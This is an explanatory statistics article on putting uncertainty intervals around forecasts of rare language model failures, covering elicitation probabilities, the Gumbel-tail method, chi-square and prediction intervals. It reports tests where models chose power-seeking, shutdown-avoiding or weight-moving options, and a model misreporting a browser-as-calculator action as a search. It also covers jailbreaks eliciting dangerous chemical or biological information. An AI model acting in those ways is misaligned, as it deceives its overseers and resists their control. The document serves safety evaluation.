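# Uncertainty estimates for statistical forecasts of rare language model failures

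## Rare failures, elicitation probabilities and kinds of interval

A statistical forecast of rare language model failures uses a small number of test queries to estimate how a model will misbehave over a very large number of real ones. An uncertainty estimate is a range around that forecast, with a claim about how often such ranges contain the true value. Forecasts are needed because models receive far more queries in deployment than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, also titled *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's refusals) that fails in thousands of test attempts but works at least once across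 a million real ones.

Larger evaluations can measure rarer failures, but some failures will still be too rare to measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with an unreleased model. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases, but could not expect to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a failure triggered by one prompt in a hundred million. A developer who tested a million prompts would probably miss it, but it would come up about a hundred times if users sent ten billion.

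### Elicitation probabilities and the tail

A single sampled answer either shows the unwanted behaviour or doesn't, so it gives very little information. After one answer, a query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will usually look the same as one that it always refuses. Jones and colleagues therefore work with the **elicitation probability** of each query, which is the probability p that one sampled answer to that query shows the behaviour. They found that many queries have small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, including jailbreaks that the model refuses on most attempts. So an evaluation with no observed failures still yields a probability for every query, and some of these probabilities are higher than others.

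Elicitation probabilities can span many orders of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues convert them to an **elicitation score**, ψ = −log(−log p), with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It is about −3.0 for a probability of one in a billion, −2.6 for one in a million, −1.5 for 1%, 0.37 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%. The scale heavily compresses low probabilities, so an interval that looks narrow in ψ can span several orders of magnitude in p. For example, adding 1 to the score raises p to the power 1/e, or about 0.37, which takes a probability of one in a million to roughly 0.6%.

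Two more definitions describe how scores vary across queries. The **survival function** S(t) is the fraction of queries, in the population that deployment draws from, whose score exceeds t. The **tail quantile** Q(N) inverts this function. It is the value that the top 1/N of queries reach or exceed, so a randomly drawn query has probability 1/N of reaching it. Q(100) is the 99th percentile and Q(10,000) is the 99.99th. If Q_ψ(N) is the quantile expressed as a score, its value as a probability is exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(N))). This conversion preserves order, so converting both ends of a range for the score gives a range for the probability.

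### Three risks that can come apart

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of N queries:

- The **worst-query risk** is the largest elicitation probability among the N queries. They forecast it as Q(N).
- The **behaviour frequency** is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If Q(n′) equals the threshold, the frequency is 1/n′.
- The **aggregate risk** is the probability that at least one of N answers, one per query, shows the behaviour: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). They simulate it, drawing ordinary elicitation probabilities from the evaluation results and the most extreme ones from the forecast.

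Two hypothetical models show why a single number is not enough. Model A has an elicitation probability of 0.0005 on every query. Model B has an elicitation probability of 0.9 on one query in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Each model then receives 10,000 queries.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.0005, always | 0.9 in about 63% of deployments, otherwise 0 |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
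| Aggregate risk | 99.3% | at least 90% if a bad query arrives, otherwise 0; 59% on average |

Model A is almost certain to fail at least once, even though no single query is likely to make it fail. Model B is harmless on nearly every query, but someone who finds the bad one can make it fail almost every time. Jones and colleagues found model A's pattern in practice, with high aggregate risk in cases where no individual query had a high elicitation probability.

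### What a clean test record shows without assumptions about the tail

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 queries independently from the deployment population, samples one answer to each, and sees no failures. Let q be the chance that one answer to one random query fails, which is the average elicitation probability. A model with failure rate q produces a clean record of 1,000 with probability (1 − q)^1000. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving gives

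q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%.

The 95% upper bound is 0.3% because any higher rate would have produced no failures less than one time in twenty. Clopper and Pearson published the exact method in 1934, according to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026). Medical statisticians use the shortcut 3/n, the "rule of three", for safety claims that rest on an absence of adverse events. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls their discussion seminal.

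The bound is valid but very loose. A rate of 0.3% allows about 300 failures in 100,000 queries. The bound is nearly useless for aggregate risk. After 1,000 answers with no failures, the upper bound on the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 is 95%, and for the next 100,000 it is 1 − 0.05^100, which is practically 1.

Rearranging the formula gives log(0.05)/log(1 − ε) as the number of failure-free trials needed to exclude failure rates above ε. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this as a rule for when to stop testing. Excluding rates above one in a million takes about three million failure-free trials, and excluding rates above one in a billion takes about three billion. About 100,000 would exclude rates above 0.003%, which is roughly the detection threshold that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting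 LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, preregistered for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic.

Measuring elicitation probabilities doesn't solve this problem without an assumption about the tail. If the developer measures p for all 1,000 queries, the same calculation shows, at 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of the population exceeds the highest value measured, so that value is an upper bound for Q(334) or so. The measurements alone give no upper bound below 1 for Q(100,000). If one in 5,000 queries in the population always produces the failure, there is an 82% chance that the evaluation includes none of them.

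The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues gets from Q(334) to Q(100,000) by extending a straight line through the ten highest scores. Other methods change the sampling instead. N ordinary samples contain on average only N times p examples of an event with probability p, so Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split the rare event into a chain of milder ones, each fairly common given the one before, and multiply the conditional probabilities (six steps of one in ten make one in a million). Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, though, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of harm for a single query by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the answers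 to recover the original model's probability. Schwarzer and Niekum study extrapolation because, they argue, provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous, even in an evaluation.

All of these calculations, including the assumption-free one, need test conditions that match deployment. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the action as a search. They estimated 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute the gap mostly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a binomial bound does not account for.

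### Confidence, prediction and credible intervals

A **confidence interval** is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as q or Q(N). A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated samples, produces ranges containing the true value at least 95% of the time. The 95% describes the procedure, since any particular range either contains the true value or does not. A **one-sided bound** puts all the permitted error on one side. Someone deciding whether to release a model mostly cares about the upper side. For 1,000 trials with no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.30%, while a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% error on each side, extends to 0.37%.

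**Coverage** is the rate at which intervals contain the quantity they are meant to contain. For the exact binomial bound, it can be calculated directly. With a true failure rate of 0.5% and 1,000 trials, the probability of seeing no failures is 0.0067, and the probability of seeing exactly one is 0.033. The upper bound is 0.30% in the first case and about 0.47% in the second, so both are below the true rate. With two or more failures, the bound is above it. The bound therefore misses 4.0% of the time, which gives 96% coverage at this failure rate. Coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate. An interval around an extrapolated tail has no such guarantee unless the assumed tail is correct, so its stated 95% coverage needs to be checked.

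A **credible interval** is a Bayesian interval. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantity, and updates it on the data. Given that prior, the interval contains the quantity with the stated probability, which is how people often wish they could read a confidence interval. The result depends on the prior. With a flat prior on q, 1,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper credible bound of 0.30%, practically the same as before. With the Jeffreys prior, a common default that puts more weight near 0 and 1, the same trials give about 0.19%. Williams and colleagues use a smoothing formula, (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K failures in N trials, so that categories with no observed cases do not produce infinite ratios. It equals the average of q after updating the Jeffreys prior on the data. For 1,000 trials without a failure it gives 0.05%,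 which is a point estimate, not a bound.

A **prediction interval** is a range for a future random outcome, such as the number of failures next month or the worst query in one deployment. It has to account for uncertainty about the population and random variation in the outcome itself.

As Schwarzer and Niekum explain, a deployer would like to know the worst-query risk, the highest score that deployment will produce, but that score is random, so the forecast targets a fixed tail quantile near it, Q(N), the score that one query in N exceeds on average. If the developer knew the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities, a confidence interval for Q(10,000) would shrink to a single point, but the worst of 10,000 queries would still vary from one deployment to the next. The chance that all N queries fall below Q(n) is (1 − 1/n)^N, or about e^(−N/n). For N = 10,000, setting this chance to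 2.5% and then to 97.5% gives a 95% prediction interval for the worst query from about Q(2,700) to Q(395,000). In practice the developer must also estimate those quantiles, which adds further uncertainty.

Model B is a cruder example of the same point. Its Q(10,000) is exactly 0.9, yet 37% of deployments contain no query that can make it fail. A developer who publishes a confidence interval for the tail quantile as "the range for the worst jailbreak we will see" has mislabelled it, and with a large evaluation set the interval will be far too narrow for that purpose. The distinction also affects how to read reported accuracy. Jones and colleagues test their forecasts of Q(N) against the largest elicitation probability in simulated deployments. They describe this maximum as a random variable, so even a perfect forecast of the quantile would show some error.

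Jones and colleagues attached no ranges to their forecasts and listed uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. Such a range would need to account for at least four sources of error. The most familiar is the small sample: the line is fitted to only ten scores, and a different evaluation set of the same size would have given a different line. The assumed tail may also be wrong, because scores can follow a straight line as far as the evaluation reaches and bend beyond it. Some failure types may never have entered the sample, like the one prompt in a hundred million, in which case the highest scores describe only the kinds of query that did. Finally, the elicitation probabilities are themselves measurements, with their own error. In their main misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes little compute but misses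 other wordings of the same instructions. When they sampled answers instead, they took 100 per query, or 500 where few queries had produced any harmful answer, and 500 answers to a query that fails one time in 10,000 will usually include no failures.

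## How a tail forecast is made and how far it has missed

The Gumbel-tail method draws a straight line through the ten highest elicitation scores in an evaluation and extends it to queries rarer than any the evaluation contained. Jones and colleagues make a forecast in these steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m evaluation queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
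2. Sort the scores and keep the ten highest.
3. Estimate the survival function S at each of the ten. The i-th highest score gets i/(m + 1), so with 1,000 queries the top score gets 1/1,001 and the tenth gets 10/1,001.
4. Fit the line log S = aψ + b by ordinary least squares, with log S as the dependent variable. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Set S to 1/N and solve for the score, which gives Q_ψ(N) = −(log N + b)/a.
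6. Convert the score back to a probability, exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(N))).

Jones and colleagues' paper doesn't state which fraction it uses in step 3. Schwarzer and Niekum inferred i/(m + 1) from the points and the fitted line in one of that paper's figures. Step 5 needs care because equation 5 of the original paper has log N − b in the bracket, while the preceding line implies log N + b.

### A worked forecast

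Take a hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 queries whose ten highest scores give a = −5 and b = −16.41. For the top query in 1,000, log N is 6.91, so the forecast score is −(6.91 − 16.41)/(−5) = −1.90, or a probability of about 0.12%. For larger deployments the same line gives:

| Deployment size N | log N | Forecast score | Forecast elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.90 | 0.12% |
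| 10,000 | 9.21 | −1.44 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 11.51 | −0.98 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | −0.52 | 19% |

The **tail scale** σ is how much the score rises when log N rises by one. It equals −1/a, which is 0.2 here, so each tenfold increase in N adds 0.46 to the score. In terms of probabilities, the line is a power law: −log p = 26.6 × N^(−0.2). A hundredfold increase in deployment size multiplies −log p by 0.4, which raises the forecast from 0.12% to 7%.

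On the fitted line, the ten highest elicitation probabilities run from about 0.0025% to 0.12% and sum to about 0.24%, so a test that sampled one answer per query would almost certainly have found no failures. The ten scores span only one factor of ten in rarity, from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000, and a forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line by another two factors of ten.

The same line forecasts the other two risks. An elicitation probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.37, which the line reaches at N ≈ 84 million, so the forecast behaviour frequency for that threshold is one in 84 million. If the line holds for the top 1% of queries and the rest contribute almost nothing, the average elicitation probability is about nine in a million. The aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 answers, is then nearly 60%, compared with a forecast of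 7% for the worst query.

The sign mistake in equation 5 would greatly distort forecasts made with the printed formula. In this example, the formula gives a score of 4.66 for the top query in 1,000, which corresponds to a probability of 99%, when the highest probability in the evaluation was about 0.12%. Jones and colleagues could hardly have obtained the errors they report with that formula, so the mistake is presumably only in the text. Schwarzer and Niekum print the correct version.

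### Why the tail might be straight

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many independent draws from one distribution. As the number of draws grows, the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, either fails to converge or converges to one of three types of distribution: the Gumbel (for light tails), the Fréchet (for heavy tails), or the Weibull (for tails with an upper limit).

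For the Gumbel distribution, the log of the survival function is approximately a straight line when x is large. With location μ and scale β, the survival function is S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)). When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) ≈ ε for small ε, so log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β, a line with slope −1/β. The scores themselves need not follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as the distribution of their maximum tends towards one. *An entropic view of Pickands' theorem* (2008) gives the corresponding result for values above a high threshold. In the Gumbel case, their excesses over the threshold follow an exponential distribution, whose log survival function is exactly linear.

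The theory does not determine which of the three types applies to elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of pretraining, in which the log of a model's average loss on held-out text falls roughly linearly with the log of the training compute. That loss is the negative log probability of the desired text. They suggest that picking the highest elicitation probability p out of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, in which each extra query acts like another step, so −log(−log p) for the best query might rise linearly with log n. They offer this as intuition, and the argument is weak because extra queries are independent draws that, unlike training steps, don't change the model. The evidence for the linear relationship therefore has to come mostly from how well it forecasts.

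Even if the Gumbel type is right, the line may be straight only locally. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) gives the exponential and normal distributions as common examples of the Gumbel type, but of these only the exponential has an exactly straight tail. For a normal distribution, log survival falls by about 3.4 per standard deviation at the top 1 in 1,000 and by about 4.5 at the top 1 in 100,000, so a line extended from the first point at its slope would overestimate survival at the second. According to *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022), Fisher and Tippett, who derived the three types, found that maxima of normal data approach the Gumbel so slowly that a different approximation works better in numerical work. Extreme value theory therefore makes a straight line reasonable far enough into the tail, but it does not guarantee that the top ten of 1,000 queries are far enough.

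### Tests on misuse queries

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. For each piece, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw the information out of another model. They removed queries that already contained the key term, then computed the elicitation probability of each remaining query for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models (the versions before training as assistants).

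They split the scored queries into as many non-overlapping groups as possible, each with an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each evaluation set to forecast the worst-query risk, then compared the forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the matching deployment set. A pool of 100,000 queries yields nine groups at the smallest deployment size but only one at 50,000 or more, so the results for the longest forecasts come from far fewer trials.

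The **log-normal baseline** assumes that all the scores, typical and extreme, follow one normal distribution. It takes the mean and standard deviation of the m evaluation scores and computes the expected maximum of n draws. Extreme value theory does not rule this baseline out, because normal scores also belong to the Gumbel type. The baseline infers the tail from average queries, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest-scoring queries.

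The table gives the mean absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual value, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency, single evaluation sets | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency, forecasts averaged over sets | 0.38 | 3.45 |
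| Misuse, aggregate risk, 1,000 evaluation queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk, evaluation maximum below 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For worst-query risk, the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude corresponds to a factor of about 50, against about 250 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average to bring the mean up to 1.7, even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten. A range of plus or minus 1.7 would therefore be too wide for most forecasts and far too narrow for the rest.

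When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues repeat this figure in Anthropic's plain-language account but omit the 72%. The evaluation set is close to the largest they tried, which helps the forecasts. If they split the queries the same way here, each combination of target and model allows only one trial, so the figure describes at most 76 forecasts.

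Increasing the evaluation from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68, but the baseline's by only 0.08. The baseline clearly got worse as deployments grew. Jones and colleagues write that the Gumbel-tail method did too, but between deployments of 10,000 and 90,000, its error fell from 1.29 to 1.21 with 1,000 evaluation queries and from 2.15 to 1.33 with 100. Longer forecasts are unlikely to be easier, and the small number of trials at the largest sizes may explain the pattern.

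The average absolute errors for worst-query risk were all below 0.02 on the plain probability scale, but this is little evidence of accuracy. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so a forecast of zero would also have come close.

The largest deployments in the aggregate-risk test had 500,000 queries, and the Gumbel-tail error at that size was 1.36. Jones and colleagues built deployments that large by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, so the larger deployments contain more answers but no new kinds of query. They note that this slightly understates the true aggregate risk.

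### Too high more often than too low

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, and the log-normal baseline did so in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model, so the lower rate favours the Gumbel-tail method. The 34% rate is also evidence of bias because, as Jones and colleagues point out, an unbiased method should underestimate about half the time.

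Schwarzer and Niekum later showed that fitting a line to ten scores produces some upward bias even when the tail is perfectly straight. One cause is the fraction in step 3. The true survival fraction at the i-th highest score averages i/(m + 1), but the fit uses logarithms, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. The true log survival at the top score is on average about 0.58 lower than the assigned value, while at the tenth score it is only about 0.05 lower. The assigned values are therefore too close together, and the line rises too fast as queries get rarer. The other cause is the direction of the regression. The fit regresses log survival on the score and then solves for the score, which gives a faster-rising line than regressing the score on log survival, unless the points lie exactly on a line.

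When a forecast extends a hundredfold beyond a large evaluation set, the two effects together put it an average of 2.1 tail scales above the true quantile. If the line in the worked example were the true tail, forecasts for 100,000 queries would average a score of about −0.56, which converts to a probability of 17%. The true score would be −0.98, or 7%. Measured against the highest score in the deployment, the bias grows from 0.8 tail scales for a tenfold extrapolation to 2.3 for a thousandfold one. This fits a remark by Jones and colleagues, in their work on automated red-teaming, that their forecasts run slightly high and that the overestimate grows with the length of the forecast.

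Schwarzer and Niekum advise against treating this bias as a built-in safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores in the fit, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. They also found cases where it was far too small to serve as one. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, from the WildChat collection of chatbot conversations, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues generated their misuse queries with one model and one set of instructions for each target, so their queries may vary less than real traffic, and their 34% figure may not apply to it.

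### What averaging reveals about sampling noise

The behaviour-frequency tests best indicate how much of the error comes from the choice of evaluation queries. For these tests, Jones and colleagues used the probability of a key word within the harmful answer, because the full answer was usually too unlikely to cross any interesting threshold. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each target and forecast how often the probability would exceed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They kept only cases where the true frequency was below one in m, so that a typical evaluation set would contain no query above the threshold.

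Single Gumbel-tail forecasts had an average error of 0.80 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about six. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts (in log space) over all the random evaluation sets for the same setting, the error fell to 0.38, or a factor of about 2.4. Averaging cancels errors that vary between evaluation sets but not errors that all the sets share. If the errors of both the single and the averaged forecasts are roughly bell-shaped and centred on zero, the mean absolute error is proportional to the standard deviation, so the averaged forecasts have about (0.38/0.80)² ≈ 0.23 times the squared error of single ones. By this rough estimate, about three-quarters of the squared error in single forecasts came from the random choice of evaluation set.

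The baseline's error fell only slightly, from 3.66 to 3.45. Nearly all of it was common to every evaluation set, as expected when a distribution has the wrong shape. This kind of error is much more visible in behaviour frequencies than in worst-query risk. With a slope of −5, an error of 0.46 in the score changes the frequency by a factor of ten, so a moderate error in the tail quantile produces a very large error in the frequency.

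A developer usually has one evaluation set and cannot average over a thousand. An interval can still account for the sampling noise, because the ten scores give some indication of how much the line would move with new queries. It cannot account for the shared error of 0.38 in the same way, because that error remains after the noise has averaged out. Some of that error may come from the test itself, since the "true" frequencies come from a pool of about 100,000 queries, where a frequency of one in 50,000 means only two queries.

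Raising the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error of a single forecast only from 0.84 to 0.76. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the condition on the true frequency restricts larger evaluations to rarer behaviours. The improvement is also small because the line is still fitted to only ten points, even though a larger evaluation moves the ten highest scores further into the tail and shortens the extrapolation. Schwarzer and Niekum note that fitting more scores would often reduce the noise but would require the tail to be straight over a longer stretch.

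### Misaligned actions

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to non-adversarial use. They generated about 100,000 system prompts (the instructions with which a developer sets up an assistant) for fields such as sales, medicine and education. Under these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights to another location. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option, and they forecast it for the worst system prompt for a given question.

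Across all questions, the average absolute error in the probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. This test is hard to compare with the misuse test, where the errors look far larger. A model choosing between two options often gives the misaligned one a substantial probability, which leaves little room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

The forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the evaluation makes the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases, the Gumbel-tail method had an error of 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline, a much smaller advantage than in the overall figures. When Jones and colleagues combined answers over random groups of ten questions, the baseline had a slightly smaller absolute error (0.06 against 0.07) but a larger log error. The errors were in the same direction as for misuse, and the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst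 prompt for a single question in 24% of forecasts.

For behaviour frequency, the Gumbel-tail method still had a much lower log error than the baseline, 1.05 against 4.10. Averaging over evaluation sets again roughly halved its error, to 0.54. Jones and colleagues write that averaging left the baseline's error unchanged, but their appendix shows it rising from 4.10 to 5.39. Averaging forecasts cannot increase the mean absolute error over a fixed set of cases with fixed weights, so the two figures were probably calculated with different weights. If the misuse figures have the same problem, the three-quarters estimate for sampling noise is less reliable than it looks.

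### The gaps that Jones and colleagues name

Jones and colleagues suggest improving each forecast by testing which extreme value distribution fits the scores, modelling whether the evaluation set captures the behaviour of the tail, and adding an uncertainty estimate. They did not study changes in the kinds of query between evaluation and deployment, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

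Their largest deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean generating and scoring that many. They suggest that reaching such scales needs only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot, which seems optimistic. On that plot, the distance from 1,000 queries to a billion is three times the distance from 1,000 to 100,000, and the effect of any error in the line's slope grows in proportion to the distance.

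## Intervals for the error that comes from a small sample

Suppose elicitation scores have an exactly exponential tail, so that log survival is a straight line above some threshold, and the developer has measured every elicitation probability without error. The forecast is still uncertain, because the developer estimates the line from about ten scores. The error from this small sample is the easiest to express as an interval, since its size follows from the assumed tail. The intervals are wide, even though they leave out the other sources of error.

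In an exponential tail with threshold u, the amount by which a score exceeds u is its **excess**, and the fraction of excesses larger than y is e^(−y/σ). The average excess is therefore the tail scale σ. This is the ξ = 0 case of the generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, which *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) applies to language model evaluations. If a fraction S(u) of queries exceeds the threshold, the tail quantile is

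Q_ψ(N) = u + σ × log(N × S(u)).

The logarithm multiplies any error in σ.

### Why regression standard errors do not apply

In the Gumbel-tail method, the standard error that statistical software reports for the fitted slope is a poor basis for an interval. Its formula treats the scores as fixed and assumes that the log survival values scatter around the line independently and with equal variance. In this method, however, the scores are random, and rank alone determines the log survival values.

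Sorting also makes the scores dependent. With ten excesses from an exponential tail, the gap between the threshold and the lowest score averages σ/10, the next gap averages σ/9, and so on up to the gap between the two highest scores, which averages σ. The gaps are independent, but each score is the threshold plus all the gaps below it, so neighbouring scores share all but one of their gaps. The correlation between the fifth- and sixth-highest scores is about 0.83. The variances are also very unequal, with a standard deviation of 1.24σ for the highest score and only 0.1σ for the tenth-highest.

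Sorted points tend to lie close to some line even when its slope is badly wrong, and the formula gives a smaller standard error when the residuals are smaller. If the ten scores fell exactly on a line, it would give a standard error of zero. But no unbiased estimate of σ from ten independent exponential excesses can have a standard error below σ/√10, or 32% of σ.

### A chi-square interval from ten exceedances

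The average excess ȳ avoids the problem of ordering, because an average is the same in any order. It is also the maximum likelihood estimate of σ, which is the value that makes the observed excesses most probable. For k independent exponential excesses,

2kȳ/σ follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom.

That distribution contains no unknown quantities. With ten excesses, it is a chi-square distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, and 95% of its values lie between 9.59 and 34.17. Solving for σ gives a 95% confidence interval from 20ȳ/34.17 to 20ȳ/9.59.

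In the worked example, the fitted line puts the top 1 in 100 queries at a score of −2.36. Suppose ten of the 1,000 scores exceed this threshold by an average of 0.2, so the average excess and the fitted line both give a tail scale σ of 0.2. The interval for σ then runs from 0.117 to 0.417. Going from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 100,000 adds log(1,000) × σ, or 6.91σ, to the score. Every forecast in the table rises with σ, so calculating a forecast at each end of the interval for σ gives the ends of that forecast's interval.

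| | Lower end | Estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail scale σ | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.417 |
| Q(100,000), as a score | −1.55 | −0.98 | 0.52 |
| Q(100,000), as a probability | 0.9% | 7% | 55% |
| Frequency of queries above 50% | 1 in 1.3 trillion | 1 in 84 million | 1 in 69,000 |
| Aggregate risk, 100,000 answers | 16% | 58% | over 99.9% |

The 7% forecast is compatible with a worst jailbreak that almost never works and with one that works more than half the time. The interval for the behaviour frequency spans seven orders of magnitude, from about 8 × 10⁻¹³ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The aggregate-risk figures still assume that queries outside the top 1% contribute almost nothing. A developer who is concerned only about underestimating the danger can use a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is 44% for Q(100,000).

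The relative width of the interval for σ depends only on the number of exceedances. If 3,000 queries produced thirty scores above the same threshold, with the same average excess, the interval for Q(100,000) would run from 2% to 25%. With 10,000 queries and a hundred exceedances, it would run from 3.4% to 14%.

These intervals treat the threshold's rank as exact, but ten exceedances in 1,000 queries are compatible with a true rate between 0.48% and 1.83%, by the exact binomial method. If σ were known to be 0.2, the forecast would range only from about 4.6% to 9.5% because of this uncertainty. The uncertainty in the rate accounts for about 2% of the forecast's variance on the score scale, because the error in σ is multiplied by 6.91 and the error in the log of the rate is not. A developer who picks the threshold after seeing the data can use the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten excesses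 and still gives a chi-square distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. Using the tenth-highest score leaves only nine excesses and 18 degrees of freedom.

The assumption that the scores are independent matters much more. Jones and colleagues met this assumption in their misuse tests by sampling queries independently from a single prompt for each target. But a collection of jailbreaks may contain many variations on a few templates. If ten high scores carry only as much information as three independent ones, the interval for Q(100,000) runs from 0.3% to 99%.

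### The worst query in one deployment

The table gives confidence intervals for fixed properties of the query population, not prediction intervals for the highest score in a particular deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this highest score exceeds Q(N) with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as N grows. Q(N) is a typical score for the worst query, but most deployments will contain a query that scores higher.

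A perfect forecast of Q(N) would therefore fall below the realised maximum 63% of the time, rather than 50%. In the misuse tests of Jones and colleagues, forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which points to a stronger upward bias than the comparison with 50% suggests.

For an exponential tail, the highest score among N queries is very nearly Q_ψ(N) + σG, where G follows the standard Gumbel distribution. G is above zero 63% of the time, averages 0.58, and lies between −1.31 and 3.68 in 95% of cases. Even if the developer in the worked example knew that σ was exactly 0.2, the 95% prediction interval for the worst of 100,000 queries would run from about 3% to 28%, and a larger evaluation could not narrow it.

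A prediction interval for a real evaluation has to combine this variation with the uncertainty in σ. Taking the worst case for both would give a range from 0.4% to 88%, which is too wide for a 95% interval because the two extremes rarely occur together. An exact calculation uses the ratio

(highest deployment score − u)/ȳ = (log(1,000) + G)/(C/20),

where C follows a chi-square distribution with 20 degrees of freedom and is independent of G. The unknown σ has cancelled, so the right-hand side has a known distribution. Numerical integration puts its middle 95% between about 4.0 and 16.6. Multiplying both ends by 0.2 and adding the threshold gives scores from −1.56 to 0.96, or probabilities from 0.9% to 68%.

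| 95% interval | What varies | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction interval, tail known | The deployment | 3% to 28% |
| Confidence interval for Q(100,000) | The evaluation | 0.9% to 55% |
| Prediction interval, tail estimated | Both | 0.9% to 68% |

The lower ends of the last two intervals are almost equal because the worst query is usually above Q(N), which offsets the extra spread on that side. On the score scale, uncertainty in σ accounts for about 74% of the combined variance, and the deployment accounts for the rest. The two would contribute about equally at 29 exceedances, and with more exceedances the deployment would contribute most of the variance.

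### Other ways to calculate the interval

The chi-square interval requires an exponential tail and has no simple equivalent when the developer must also estimate the tail shape. Several more general methods can be used in that case. Applying them first to the exponential tail, where the exact answer is known, shows how well they work with only ten exceedances.

The **delta method** approximates the forecast as a linear function of the estimate and treats the estimate as normally distributed. The standard error of the forecast score is 6.91 × 0.2/√10 = 0.44, which gives a 95% interval from 0.2% to 32% after conversion to probabilities. Both ends are too low. In repeated samples, this interval would miss the true value about 10% of the time instead of 5%, almost always by falling below it, which is the dangerous direction for a release decision.

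The interval also depends on which quantity the developer approximates as normal. Using log σ gives an interval from 0.6% to 44%, which is better than using the probability itself, since that gives −9% to 23% and so includes negative probabilities.

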